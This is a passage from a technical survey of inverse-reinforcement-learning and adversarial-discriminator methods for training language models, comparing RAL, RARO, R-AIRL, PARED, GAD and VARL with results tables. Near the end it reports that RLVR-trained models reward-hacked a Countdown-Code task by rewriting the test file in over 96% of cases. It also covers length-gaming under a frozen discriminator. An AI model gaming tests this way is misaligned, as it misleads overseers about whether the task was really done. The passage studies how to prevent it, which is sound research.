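The Countdown-Code figures are average rewards, and a wrong program in the right format earns 0.2. The SFT model therefore solved between 31% and 45% of the puzzles, and the best RAL model between 85% and 88%.

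The SFT models were trained on answers alone and tested with reasoning switched off. Their 0.5% score on multiplication shows how poorly a small model multiplies without writing out the steps, but not that SFT would fail if the demonstrations included worked steps.

SFT does much better on the chemistry task, where Bou and colleagues suggest that explicit reasoning matters less. Ethanol is "CCO" in SMILES and C2H6O as a formula, so the model has to count the letters and add the hydrogen atoms that SMILES omits. An 8B network can apparently do most of this without written steps, whereas the middle digits of a product depend on a much longer chain of carries. SFT also gets more information from each example, because the reference gives every token of the correct formula, even one the model would almost never have found by itself, while a rollout returns a single number.

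That also helps explain why RAL beat RLVR here. If the generator solves a problem 5% of the time, about 66% of groups of eight rollouts contain no correct answer, and a yes-or-no verifier provides no learning signal for those groups. Bou and colleagues found that many more groups had differing rewards under RAL. A verifier that gave partial credit for nearly correct formulas might let RLVR match RAL.

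On the other two tasks, RAL's lead over RLVR is within the error bars. RAL also trained for longer than the baselines, and the reported scores come from each method's best checkpoint on the evaluation problems, which favours methods with more checkpoints. It is therefore fair to say that RAL matches RLVR in these results, but not that it surpasses it.

Discriminator size strongly affected the results. On Countdown-Code, performance levelled off or got worse when training with small discriminators, and the best result needed a discriminator about 19 times the size of the generator. The discriminator isn't needed after training, but it adds to the developer's training costs.

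Bou and colleagues interpret their results as a sign that larger discriminators are better at recognising correct answers, but larger discriminators may also be better at memorising them. Multiplication training runs for 3,000 steps with 128 prompts each, so it covers its 20,000 problems about 19 times, and the discriminator can learn from the reference answer each time. A discriminator that had memorised these answers would work as an exact-match verifier. The generator's scores on new problems show that it learned to multiply, but not how the discriminator judged its answers.

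For Countdown-Code, the discriminator's prompt also stated the rules for a valid solution, and a program had filtered the reference answers for correctness. For multiplication, the prompt described the reference answers as exact products. These tasks test whether RAL can train a generator without a verifier in the training loop, but they are a weaker test of whether a discriminator can learn from examples alone what makes an answer good.

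### Writing abstracts

Open-ended writing is a better test of learning from reference answers alone, since no verifier exists. In one experiment, the generator always received the same instruction, to write a plausible research abstract, while all 5,000 references were biomedical. With a 14B discriminator, the share of biomedical abstracts rose to nearly 100%. The variety of topics fell at first but recovered.

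Bou and colleagues also tried Claude Haiku 4.5 as a fixed discriminator, with a prompt that specified the biomedical domain. The reward rose steadily, but 125 of the final 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. A discriminator that keeps training would soon learn that oysters are a sign of generated text. The comparison is imperfect because Haiku compared pairs of abstracts and gave a yes-or-no reward, while RAL's discriminator scored single abstracts with a probability. The experiment also had no SFT baseline, and SFT on biomedical abstracts would presumably pick up the topic too.

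The larger experiment used titles and abstracts of grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A generator with 32 billion parameters wrote an abstract for each title, and the discriminator had 235 billion parameters. Evaluators saw a real and a generated abstract for the same title and had to pick the generated one. The table shows how often they chose wrongly, so 50% means they could not tell the difference. The human evaluators all had or were working towards a PhD in a biomedical field.

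| Generator | Five language models fooled | Human experts fooled |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B before training | at most 4% | 44% |
| SFT | 4% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1% | 37% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | 27% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0% | 21% |
| RAL | 35% | 55% |

RAL has a large lead with the language-model evaluators. With human experts, the model already had much of its lead over the commercial models before training. RAL added 11 points, but its score has a 9-point margin of error, so the size of the gain is uncertain. Nobody tested SFT with human evaluators.

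An abstract can also fool the discriminator without being a good proposal. The generator is given only the title, yet its abstracts describe promising "preliminary studies" in mice, because real abstracts do. The discriminator can reward such claims but cannot check them. Bou and colleagues propose giving both models real research results, which would at least let the discriminator penalise claims that contradict those results.

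### RARO: one model in both roles

Cai and colleagues had earlier developed a method that also needs only final answers, called relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO). A single language model serves as both policy and discriminator. As discriminator, it reads a question with two answers, one from the expert and one from the policy, reasons about them, and names the better answer or declares a tie. GRPO trains both roles, with these rewards on the maths tasks:

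| Verdict | Discriminator's reward | Policy's reward |
|---|---|---|
| Expert's answer is better | 1 | 0 |
| Tie | 0.55 | 0.6 |
| Policy's answer is better | 0 | 1 |

The discriminator gets a higher expected reward by declaring a tie whenever it is less than 55% sure. When two answers are equally good, a tie reliably gives the policy a reward of 0.6, whereas without that option the discriminator would have to guess and the policy's reward would be random.

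When a problem has one short answer, a correct rollout looks the same as the demonstration, so the best verdict is a tie. Under these rewards, only a wrong answer that the discriminator rates above the right one can earn the full point. On DeepMath, a set of varied maths problems, the 1.5B model's discriminator labelled about 70% of comparisons as ties, while the trained policy's accuracy was 41%. If accuracy during training was no higher than that, at least about 29% of all comparisons were ties in which the policy's answer was wrong.

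Cai and colleagues tested RARO on DeepMath, on a version of Countdown where four numbers must make 24, and on poetry. The poetry score is the share of comparisons in which GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the original human one.

| Task | Model | Untrained | SFT | Logit reward | RARO | RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 1.5B | 2.0% | 40.7% | 2.2% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath | 1.5B | 29.6% | 35.7% | 37.7% | 41.3% | 50.9% |
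| DeepMath | 3B | 39.4% | 39.0% | 43.1% | 49.1% | 55.8% |
| DeepMath | 7B | 44.2% | 42.3% | 49.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry | 7B | 1.2% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 25.0% | – |

RARO beats SFT in every comparison but scores 3 to 10 points below RLVR. On DeepMath, the two larger models score slightly lower after SFT on bare answers than they do without training.

The "logit reward" column shows results for an alternative that has no discriminator and takes less compute. It rewards reasoning for making the reference answer more probable, using $\log\pi(y^*\mid x,z)$ or a closely related score. This works reasonably well on DeepMath but fails on Countdown. Cai and colleagues suspect that the untrained model's probabilities were uninformative there. Another possible reason is that many puzzles have several solutions, and reasoning that finds a different one may make the reference answer less probable.

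Cai and colleagues also tested a method closely related to SPIN, which starts from the SFT model and trains it to prefer each demonstration to its own answer. The method scored below SFT on DeepMath at every model size. The SFT model had learned to answer directly, so its rollouts may have contained little reasoning to improve.

The clearest evidence that RARO's gains come from reasoning is their dependence on its length. On Countdown, SFT scored 40.7% whatever the token limit.

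| Token limit | 256 | 512 | 1,024 | 2,048 | 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% | 40.7% |
| RARO | 33.1% | 40.9% | 51.2% | 54.4% | 61.3% |

With 256 tokens, RARO does worse than SFT, and with 512 they are level, so an application that needs short, fast answers may do better with SFT. The last column uses the model trained with a limit of 2,048 tokens, so it had learned a way of searching that kept improving its results when it had more tokens. In one example, it tried 19 combinations of 19, 11, 48 and 6 before finding $48/(19-(11+6))$.

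RARO depends on its stabilising techniques. For the 1.5B model on DeepMath, accuracy fell from 41.3% to 35.4% without a replay buffer and to 35.9% when the discriminator did not reason, about the same as SFT. Without reasoning, the discriminator declared a tie every time. Scoring answers singly instead of in pairs lowered accuracy to 36.9%. Removing the tie option (38.6%) or using two separate models (39.4%) had smaller effects, which could be noise because each score has a standard deviation of 1.9 points.

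RAL's discriminator scores single answers without reasoning and still provides a useful reward. One likely reason is that RAL uses the discriminator's probability as the reward, while RARO samples a verdict. If the probability is 0.6, RAL gives a reward of 0.6 every time, but a sampled yes-or-no verdict would give 1 about 60% of the time and 0 otherwise. RAL's discriminator also learns by ordinary classification, with the correct label for every example.

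A RARO training step took 15% longer than an RLVR step on Countdown and 32% longer on DeepMath. RARO also needed more steps, because its discriminator has to learn to tell answers apart before the reward is useful, and these extra steps added more training time than the slower steps did. On poetry, scores trended upward during training but fluctuated.

### When the demonstrations include reasoning

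*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) starts from demonstrations that do contain the expert's reasoning. SFT can imitate that reasoning directly, so the paper's method, reasoning adversarial IRL (R-AIRL), has a stronger baseline to beat.

Its discriminator assigns a probability to individual tokens of the reasoning, and the logit of that probability is the reward. The positive examples are the expert's solutions and any rollout whose final answer agrees with the expert's. The negative examples are rollouts with a different answer and expert solutions with deliberate errors, such as a changed number or a plus sign turned into a minus. The examples aren't simply split into expert text and model text, because differences in style would make the two too easy to tell apart.

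Fanconi and colleagues tried scoring only the last token ("sparse"), every fifteenth token ("interval") or every token ("dense"). They tested on grade-school maths (GSM8K), multiple-choice questions from many subjects (MMLU-Pro) and medical exam questions (MedReason). In the last column, the reward comes from a verifier.

| Task | Model | SFT | Sparse | Interval | Dense | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
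| GSM8K | Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 78.8 | 38.4 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K | Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 67.6 | 64.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K | Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 87.8 | 89.6 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 50.6 | 43.8 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro | Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 36.6 | 37.9 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 53.5 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| MedReason | Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 66.3 | 67.6 | 69.2 |
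| MedReason | Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 76.3 | 76.7 | 82.8 |
| MedReason | Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 69.1 | 69.3 | 71.8 |

The sparse reward beats SFT in seven of the nine cases. Its gains on GSM8K are about 14 to 16 points. Its other gains are at most 1.7 points, which is within the error margin of about 2. The table has no scores for the untrained models, so part of the GSM8K gap could come from SFT making a capable model worse.

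R-AIRL averages the token rewards into one score per response before the GRPO update and gives every token in the response the same weight. Denser rewards could help the policy by identifying which step went wrong, but the averaging discards that information. The dense version therefore adds the discriminator's errors on individual tokens without helping to locate the policy's errors.

The claim that the method needs no verifier is also somewhat doubtful. On these tasks, if the expert is right, checking whether an answer agrees with the expert's is the same as checking whether it is correct. This check accounts for most of the gain. In a test with a 3B model on GSM8K, it raised accuracy from 31% to 56%, and the deliberate errors added at most two more points. Someone who can run this check could use it directly as the reward. In the table, the verifier beats the best R-AIRL variant in all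 nine cases, by 1.2 to 5.2 points.

A learned reward can score answers to new questions that have no reference answer, which answer agreement can't do. Fanconi and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and picked the one with the highest average reward. This beat a random pick in 26 of 27 cases. For Qwen3-4B with the interval reward, it raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 53.5% to 62.2%, above the 57.1% from training with a verifier and sampling one answer. The largest gain, 17.4 points, is less impressive because it only raised the failed dense model's accuracy on GSM8K from 38.4% to 55.7%. Simple majority voting became competitive as the number of samples grew, and weighting the votes by reward worked best overall.

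### How the three methods compare

| | RAL | RARO | R-AIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | final answers | final answers | reasoning and answers |
| Discriminator | separate model, often larger than the generator | same model as the policy | separate token classifier |
| What it judges | one answer | an expert's and a policy's answer together | tokens of the reasoning |
| Reward | probability | sampled verdict, with ties | logit, averaged over the response |
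| Compared with SFT | far ahead on two checkable tasks, behind on one | ahead on all three tasks | ahead in seven of nine cases, clearly only on GSM8K |
| Compared with a verifier | level on two tasks, ahead on one | 3 to 10 points behind | 1 to 5 points behind |

The rows on results can't be used to rank the methods, because the tasks and models differ. Even the two Countdown tests use different puzzles and scoring rules.

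For the tasks with checkable answers, the main comparisons also lack a simple form of SFT, in which a developer samples reasoning from the model, keeps the rollouts whose answers match the reference, and fine-tunes on those. This needs no discriminator, and the gradient formula for hidden reasoning shows that it comes close to maximum-likelihood training. For open-ended writing, where matching is impossible, a stronger model could write reasoning to go with each reference answer. Cai and colleagues tried a version in which the untrained model itself wrote the reasoning. After SFT on this reasoning and the reference answers, the 7B model scored 48.6% on DeepMath, better than SFT on the answers alone but well below RARO's 57.5%. On poetry it won 5.1% of comparisons, against 25.0% for RARO.

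## Learning helpfulness and style from demonstrations

When a demonstration contains only a final answer, SFT has no reasoning to imitate. In chat, however, the demonstration is the complete reply, and SFT trains on every token of it. Online IRL therefore has to outperform a strong baseline that needs much less compute. It also has to keep the discriminator from identifying demonstrations by the demonstrator's habits, such as a favourite phrase or a typical length, instead of by what makes the replies good.

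### A reward built from eight features

Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, limit what the discriminator can see. Their method, PARED (projected alignment reward estimated from demonstrations), reduces each response to eight numbers: a helpfulness score, a harmlessness score, the shares of five topics that a topic model finds in the text, and the length in tokens. Logistic regression then estimates the probability that a response with these features is a demonstration:

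$$D(x,y) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w\cdot u(x,y) + b)}}, \qquad r(x,y) = \log D(x,y).$$

The vector $u$ contains the eight features, their squares and the product of every pair, so the discriminator has 44 weights $w$ and a constant $b$. GRPO trains the policy on this reward, with a KL penalty for diverging from the starting model. The discriminator is refitted with each new batch of rollouts, with half the weight on the original data and half on recent rollouts and their matching demonstrations.

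Having so few weights also limits what PARED can imitate. The best discriminator gives every response a probability of 50% if and only if all 44 terms have the same averages in rollouts and demonstrations. Once the averages match, training cannot correct any other differences between the texts.

GPT-5.1 wrote the paper's main demonstrations. It answered each prompt from Anthropic-HH twice, once for adults and once for children, with instructions to refuse risky requests from children. The input to the policy, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, identified the audience only as "Population: A" or "Population: B", so the policy had to learn what each label meant. Each audience had its own discriminator.

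Gemini 2.5 Flash then compared each trained model's answers with the original Qwen model's on 400 new prompts per audience, judging every pair in both orders. A pair counted as a tie if swapping the order changed the verdict, and the win rates below exclude ties.

| Demonstrations | Training | Adults | Children | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| 4,000 | PARED alone | 75.3% | 68.7% | 72.1% |
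| 4,000 | PARED after SFT | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |
| 4,000 | DPO alone | 46.6% | 47.3% | 46.9% |
| 4,000 | DPO after SFT | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
| 500 | SFT | 46.9% | 68.6% | 57.9% |
| 500 | PARED alone | 68.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| 500 | PARED after SFT | 57.8% | 72.8% | 65.5% |

PARED alone beats SFT when both have 500 demonstrations but loses when both have 4,000. The larger dataset adds 21 points for SFT but only 7.5 for PARED alone. This fits the hypothesis from Swamy and colleagues that a simple reward takes less data to learn than a policy, since PARED estimates 45 numbers per audience and SFT adjusts millions of weights. But the comparison is uneven because SFT made one pass over the data in both cases, so it had only an eighth as many updates with 500 demonstrations. PARED had 1,250 updates either way, or about 40 passes over the small dataset.

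With 4,000 demonstrations, running SFT first raises PARED's win rate by almost 14 points. With 500, it hardly changes the overall win rate, because it lowers the rate for adults by 10 points and raises the rate for children by 12. SFT probably helps more with children because the answers for them differ more from what the original model writes. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that appears in rollouts, while SFT teaches it directly.

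DPO performs closest to PARED. It treats demonstrations as the preferred answers and stored answers from the Qwen policy as the rejected ones, much like a single round of SPIN. After SFT, its margin of error overlaps with PARED's, and it needs no new rollouts during training.

### How much of the reward comes from the demonstrations

The helpfulness and harmlessness scores come from another language model, Gemma 3 27B, which rates each response from 1 to 10. PARED therefore doesn't learn from demonstrations alone. To measure how much the scores contribute, Wiliński and colleagues also trained the policy on the plain average of the two scores, without a discriminator. Starting from the original model, this policy's win rate was 72.4%, the same as PARED alone within the margin of error, so the demonstrations added nothing measurable in that setting.

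After SFT, they made a large difference. The plain average lowered the win rate from 79.0% to 73.8%, while PARED raised it to 85.8%. The scoring instructions may explain this. Even when a request is dangerous, a refusal gets 1 or 2 for helpfulness, along with 9 or 10 for harmlessness. A complete answer gets roughly the opposite scores. Both responses average about 5.5, so the plain average can't distinguish them, but the demonstrations show which one suits each audience.

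This advantage did not carry over to a second model. With Gemma 3 4B as the policy, PARED reached 51.7% alone and 61.8% after SFT, while the plain average reached 68.4% and 75.9%.

PARED's gain after SFT may also come from something other than closer imitation. Wiliński and colleagues measured the distance between the features of rollouts and demonstrations using squared maximum mean discrepancy. During PARED training, this distance fell from 0.065 to 0.020 when Qwen started from the original model, but rose from 0.0075 to 0.024 when it started from the SFT model. In the second case, the model moved away from the demonstrations in the features that PARED is meant to match, yet Gemini judged its answers more favorably. Because Gemini was the only judge, part of the gain may reflect a bias toward particular styles or longer answers, as the researchers acknowledge.

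### Freezing the discriminator

A further test shows why PARED keeps refitting its discriminator. With the discriminator frozen after its initial fit, the SFT-initialised model's answers grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. The answers grew because the discriminator favoured longer ones. With length measured in units of 2,048 tokens, the adult discriminator had a weight of 2.57 on length and 2.75 on its square. For this increase in length, these two terms alone multiply the odds that an answer counts as a demonstration by about 10.

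By the end of training, the frozen discriminator scored a random demonstration above a random rollout only 7.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The model's win rate was 58.1%, far below the 79.0% from SFT alone. With a refitted discriminator, the win rate was 85.8% and answers averaged about 650 tokens.

Leaving length out of the features also solved the problem. Win rates were then between 83% and 85% with either a frozen or a refitted discriminator. However, this removed the apparent advantage of running SFT first, because PARED alone and PARED after SFT both reached 84.6%. Results still differed by audience. PARED alone won 86% of comparisons for adults and 83% for children, while PARED after SFT won 78% and 91%. Without a length feature, the reward doesn't directly discourage long answers, so if the judge prefers them, that could explain some of these high win rates.

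### Comparing a model with its earlier self

Sun and van der Schaar (2024) also hide the demonstrator's habits, but they do it differently. They train their discriminator without demonstrations, using responses from the SFT model as positive examples and responses from the initial model as negative examples. Because the SFT model is a fine-tuned version of the initial model, their responses share many traits, and the discriminator has to distinguish them by what SFT changed.

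An ideal discriminator of this kind has the logit $\log\big(\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big)$. A developer who has both models can compute this ratio directly, so a trained discriminator is useful only if it generalises in a helpful way. The ideal reward also contains nothing about the demonstrations that SFT failed to learn, but it can push the model further in the same direction. Reinforcement learning on this reward, with a KL penalty of weight $\beta$ towards the SFT model, has the solution

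$$\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

Suppose the initial model chooses the more polite of two replies 20% of the time and SFT raises this to 50%. With $\beta = 1$, the new policy chooses the more polite reply 80% of the time, regardless of how often the demonstrator chose it. This increase helps if SFT stopped short of the desired behaviour, but otherwise it overshoots.

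Sun and van der Schaar used this reward to pick the best of several responses from the SFT model, not to train a policy. GPT-4 wrote the demonstrations for prompts from Anthropic-HH and also judged the results. The models were GPT-2 for harmlessness and Gemma 2B for helpfulness.

Responses selected by the demonstration-based reward beat ordinary SFT responses in 67.7% of harmlessness comparisons and lost 17.6%. For helpfulness, they won 93.2% and lost 2.9%. These comparisons favour the reward, because its responses were selected from many candidates and SFT produced only one. A fairer comparison used a reward model trained on human preferences to select responses in the same way. Against this model, the demonstration-based reward did better on harmlessness (42.2% wins and 22.7% losses) and slightly worse on helpfulness (31.8% wins and 38.3% losses), which is a good result for a method without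 preference labels. According to public reward models, the demonstration-based reward also selected better responses than discriminators that used the demonstrations themselves as positive examples.

PARED's discriminator uses demonstrations as positive examples, but it was only modestly useful for selecting responses. The response it selected from 16 generated by gpt-oss-20b won 58.2% of comparisons with another response from the same set. Wiliński and colleagues suggest that the 16 responses were too similar for selection to help much.

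### Imitating a stronger model's text

Many developers want to imitate a commercial model that returns text but not token probabilities. They usually do this with SFT on that model's responses. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) instead uses generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a version of GAIL whose discriminator takes the whole text as input.

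The discriminator starts as a copy of the student model with an extra layer that outputs a score. It learns to score the teacher's response above the student's response to the same prompt, using the Bradley-Terry loss as in TextGAIL. The student first trains by SFT for one pass over the data, while the discriminator learns to compare the student's responses with the teacher's. The student then trains by GRPO, with the discriminator's score as its reward.

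The teacher, GPT-5-Chat, answered 200,000 chat prompts. Training took three passes over the data for both methods, including GAD's warm-up. GPT-4o scored the answers to 500 new prompts from the same source. The teacher's own answers to these prompts scored 51.7 and averaged 329 tokens.

| Student | Before training | SFT | GAD | SFT length | GAD length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 318 | 438 |
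| Qwen2.5-7B | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 320 | 395 |

GAD beats SFT for every student. It also leads consistently on three other sets of prompts, by an average of 1.1 to 1.9 points. In almost all comparisons, people chose GAD's answers more than 50% of the time and rejected them less than 30% of the time.

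GAD's answers are 13% to 33% longer than the teacher's, while SFT's are about the same length as the teacher's. Ye and colleagues write that GAD keeps the student's original length distribution, but on these prompts its answers were also longer than the original model's. GPT-4o was instructed to consider the level of detail, which may favour long answers. The 14B student also scored higher than its teacher, which better imitation alone can't easily explain.

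A frozen discriminator failed here, as it did for PARED. After about 300 steps, the student began to write responses of up to 1,300 tokens. Updating the discriminator regularly prevented this. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) builds on GAD by adding persistent comparisons to the discriminator's training, to stabilise the reward while the student still learns from fresh rollouts.

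The warm-up mattered for both the student and the discriminator. Without SFT for the student, the 7B model's score fell from 50.8 to 49.7, still slightly above the 49.2 from SFT alone. Without a warm-up for the discriminator, the score fell to 49.0. *SODA* (2026), which proposes a "semi on-policy" alternative, also describes this warm-up as a requirement of GAD. Replacing the 3B student's 3B discriminator with a 7B one lowered the score from 48.9 to 47.8, whereas a larger discriminator helped in the experiments by Bou and colleagues on reasoning.

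### Matching features without a discriminator

Samy Jelassi and colleagues introduced energy-based fine-tuning, which needs no discriminator, in *Matching Features, Not Tokens* (2026). As Wiliński and colleagues describe it, the method computes features from the internal activations of a frozen language model. It then trains the policy so that its rollouts have the same average features as the demonstrations in the same context.

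A reward follows directly from this goal. Let $\phi(y)$ be the features of a response, and let $m_E$ and $m_\pi$ be their averages over demonstrations and rollouts for one prompt. Then

$$-\nabla\,\|m_E - m_\pi\|^2 = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[\,2\,(m_E - m_\pi)\cdot\phi(y)\;\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big].$$

The right side is a policy gradient with the reward $r(y) = 2\,(m_E - m_\pi)\cdot\phi(y)$. Suppose the features are politeness and detail, with averages of (0.8, 0.5) in demonstrations and (0.6, 0.7) in rollouts. The reward is then 0.4 times politeness minus 0.4 times detail. A polite, brief rollout with features (0.9, 0.4) gets a reward of 0.2, and a blunt, detailed one with features (0.5, 0.9) gets −0.16.

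This is closely related to the game between reward and policy in GAIL. If the reward must be a weighted sum of features and the weight vector must have length 1, the reward that best separates demonstrations from rollouts has a weight vector pointing from $m_\pi$ to $m_E$. The reward can therefore be computed with a formula instead of by training a discriminator. In practice, the method also adds an SFT loss, as several adversarial methods do.

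*Right in the Right Way* criticises this approach for matching a fixed set of feature statistics, while a discriminator can learn to detect new differences as the policy changes. This criticism only partly applies to the reward, because the reward changes as $m_\pi$ changes. But the reward can't correct a difference between rollouts and demonstrations that the frozen model's features don't register. PARED has the same limitation and uses far fewer features.

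### Combining a demonstration reward with a verifier

None of these rewards checks whether an answer is correct. A verifier does, but it ignores how the answer is written. A program that passes every test may be a complete rewrite when the user wanted a small fix. Mehul Damani and colleagues combine the two signals in VARL (verifiable and adversarial reinforcement learning), the method in *Right in the Right Way*. Its reward is a product:

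$$R(x,y) = \mathbf{1}\{y \text{ passes the verifier}\}\times D(x,\phi(y)).$$

An incorrect answer gets zero reward, no matter how human it looks. The discriminator therefore trains only on rollouts that pass, and compares them with demonstrations. The function $\phi$ determines the discriminator's input. For code, $\phi$ removes the reasoning and leaves the final program. For stories, $\phi$ uses another language model to write a short description of the plot, characters and style. When the discriminator received the full stories instead, it relied heavily on their length, and the policy's response lengths swung up and down during training.

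Damani and colleagues say that the product gives priority to correctness, which is true of a single answer but not always of a policy. A policy's average reward is its pass rate times the average $D$ of its correct answers. A policy that passes 80% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.25 has an average reward of 0.20. One that passes 50% of the time with an average $D$ of 0.45 has an average reward of 0.225, so VARL would reward the less accurate policy more.

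In the experiments, VARL lost little accuracy compared with ordinary RLVR. On a bug-fixing task with 22,000 faulty Python programs and their human corrections, VARL raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 50% to 65%, similar to RLVR, and its edits were about as small as the human ones. The model trained with RLVR tended to rewrite whole programs, despite an instruction not to. SFT and a version of VARL with only the discriminator made small edits but barely improved accuracy. This discriminator evidently did not learn to recognise correct code, so it could not have replaced the verifier.

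For story writing, the verifier was a language model that compared each story with a human one, so it could be wrong or biased. With GPT-5.5 as the final judge, VARL raised Llama-3.1-8B's win rate against human stories from 2% to 22%. RLVR did slightly better on this measure, but more than half of its stories had an ominous tone, compared with 10% of human stories. VARL's stories were more varied than RLVR's and closer to the distribution of human stories.

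The third task was Countdown-Code, a version of the previous section's arithmetic puzzle in which the model can cheat by rewriting the test file. The model trained with RLVR after SFT cheated in more than 96% of cases, even with a KL penalty towards the SFT model. The model trained with VARL cheated in 1% of cases, and its true accuracy rose from 20% to 60%. Cheating became more common around step 30 of VARL training, then fell, probably because the discriminator had learned to associate cheating with the model's outputs.

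Imitation alone would not fully explain this result, because 10% of the demonstrations also contained cheating. With an ideal discriminator, cheating would receive an above-average reward until it made up 10% of the policy's passing answers. The discriminator may have treated cheating as a sign of model-written text in general, or the policy may have cheated too rarely later in training to learn that cheating was rewarded.

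### Instead of SFT or after it

PARED and GAD both tested online IRL with and without prior SFT on the same demonstrations. The PARED rows give win rates against the original model, and the GAD rows give GPT-4o's scores, so only numbers in the same row can be compared.

| Test | SFT | Online IRL alone | Online IRL after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARED, Qwen 3B, 4,000 demonstrations | 79.0 | 72.1 | 85.8 |
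| The same, without the length feature | – | 84.6 | 84.6 |
| PARED, Qwen 3B, 500 demonstrations | 57.9 | 64.6 | 65.5 |
| The same, without the length feature | 58.0 | 70.7 | 58.0 |
| PARED, Gemma 4B, 4,000 demonstrations | 50.1 | 51.7 | 61.8 |
| PARED, Qwen 3B, 4,000 general chat demonstrations | 56.1 | 71.7 | 66.6 |
| GAD, Qwen 7B, prompts like those in training | 49.2 | 49.7 | 50.8 |
| GAD, Qwen 7B, other prompts | 48.3 | 49.7 | 50.0 |

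Adding online IRL after SFT matched or improved on SFT in every test that included both. Whether SFT should come first is less clear. Starting with SFT helped most for Gemma and for PARED with all eight features and 4,000 audience-specific demonstrations. On general chat prompts from the UltraFeedback dataset, with demonstrations from DeepSeek-V3.2, PARED did better without SFT, though the margins of error overlap. The fourth row deserves less weight, because Wiliński and colleagues chose the PARED checkpoints using the same judgements they report.

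The mixed results make sense if SFT first mainly helps when the model rarely produces the demonstrated behaviour by itself, as with the cautious answers for children, or when the discriminator can too easily separate model text from demonstrations. GAD's discriminator reads the full text and can use any difference in style, while PARED's sees only a few features, so PARED may depend less on starting close to the demonstrations. A developer with a few hundred demonstrations of behaviour the model already sometimes shows could reasonably skip SFT, but SFT first is the better choice with thousands of demonstrations of unfamiliar behaviour.

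Even the runs without SFT started from instruction-tuned models, which could already answer requests. The table therefore compares two ways to adapt a working assistant. It provides no evidence that online IRL could replace SFT for a newly pretrained model, whose first rollouts might not resemble replies.

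## What the learned reward is worth

IRL produces a reward as well as a policy, but the comparisons so far have mostly been between policies. A developer could also use the reward to score new answers or train another model, and an overseer could examine it to find out what a model's training encouraged. These uses depend on whether better answers get higher rewards, and on how far the demonstrations determine the reward.

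### Correlation with task scores

IQ-Learn computes a token's reward from the model's own logits, as $r(s,a) = \log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma v(s')$. Wulfmeier and colleagues had no true reward to compare it with, so they used task scores. They had their trained models respond to the validation prompts, added up the token rewards in each response, and computed Spearman's rank correlation between these totals and the responses' scores. A correlation of 1 means both measures rank the responses in the same order, and 0 means the two orders are unrelated.

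| Task | Score | IQ-Learn with online samples | SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR | ROUGE-1 | 0.64 | −0.05 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-2 | 0.41 | −0.04 |
| TLDR | ROUGE-Lsum | 0.65 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | BLEU | 0.43 | −0.05 |
| WMT22 | ChrF | 0.43 | −0.01 |
| GSM8K | accuracy with calculator | 0.17 | −0.02 |
| GSM8K | accuracy without calculator | 0.17 | 0.04 |

On translation, the correlation rose with the penalty weight $\lambda$. Wulfmeier and colleagues found that they needed online samples to get consistent correlations on all three tasks. They suggest that the samples help the model distinguish low-reward rollouts from high-reward demonstrations. But the penalty pulls the rewards of both towards zero. A simpler explanation is that the samples correct the values $v$ at prefixes that only rollouts reach, which are the prefixes the test depends on.

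They explain the low GSM8K figure by noting that accuracy depends only on the final number, so the rewards of most tokens in a solution are unrelated to it. The choice of statistic also lowers the figure. If a share $p$ of the answers is correct, even a reward that ranks every correct answer above every wrong one has a Spearman correlation of only $\sqrt{3p(1-p)}$. At 10% accuracy this ceiling is 0.52, and a correlation of 0.17 means that the reward ranks a random correct answer above a random wrong one about 66% of the time, which is better than guessing but far too weak to replace a verifier.

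The SFT column is harder to interpret. With $\gamma = 1$ and a value of zero after the end marker, the token rewards of a response add up to

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) = \log\pi(y\mid x) + v(x).$$

For two answers to the same prompt, $v(x)$ cancels, and the reward ranks them exactly as the model's log-probability does. For answers to different prompts, $v(x)$ affects the ranking, and SFT leaves it almost arbitrary because of the logit offsets described earlier. Suppose two such answers have log-probabilities of −5 and −8, and both prompts have a value of 3. The first answer has the higher reward. Raising all of the second prompt's logits by 4 would give the second answer the higher reward without changing the model's behavior.

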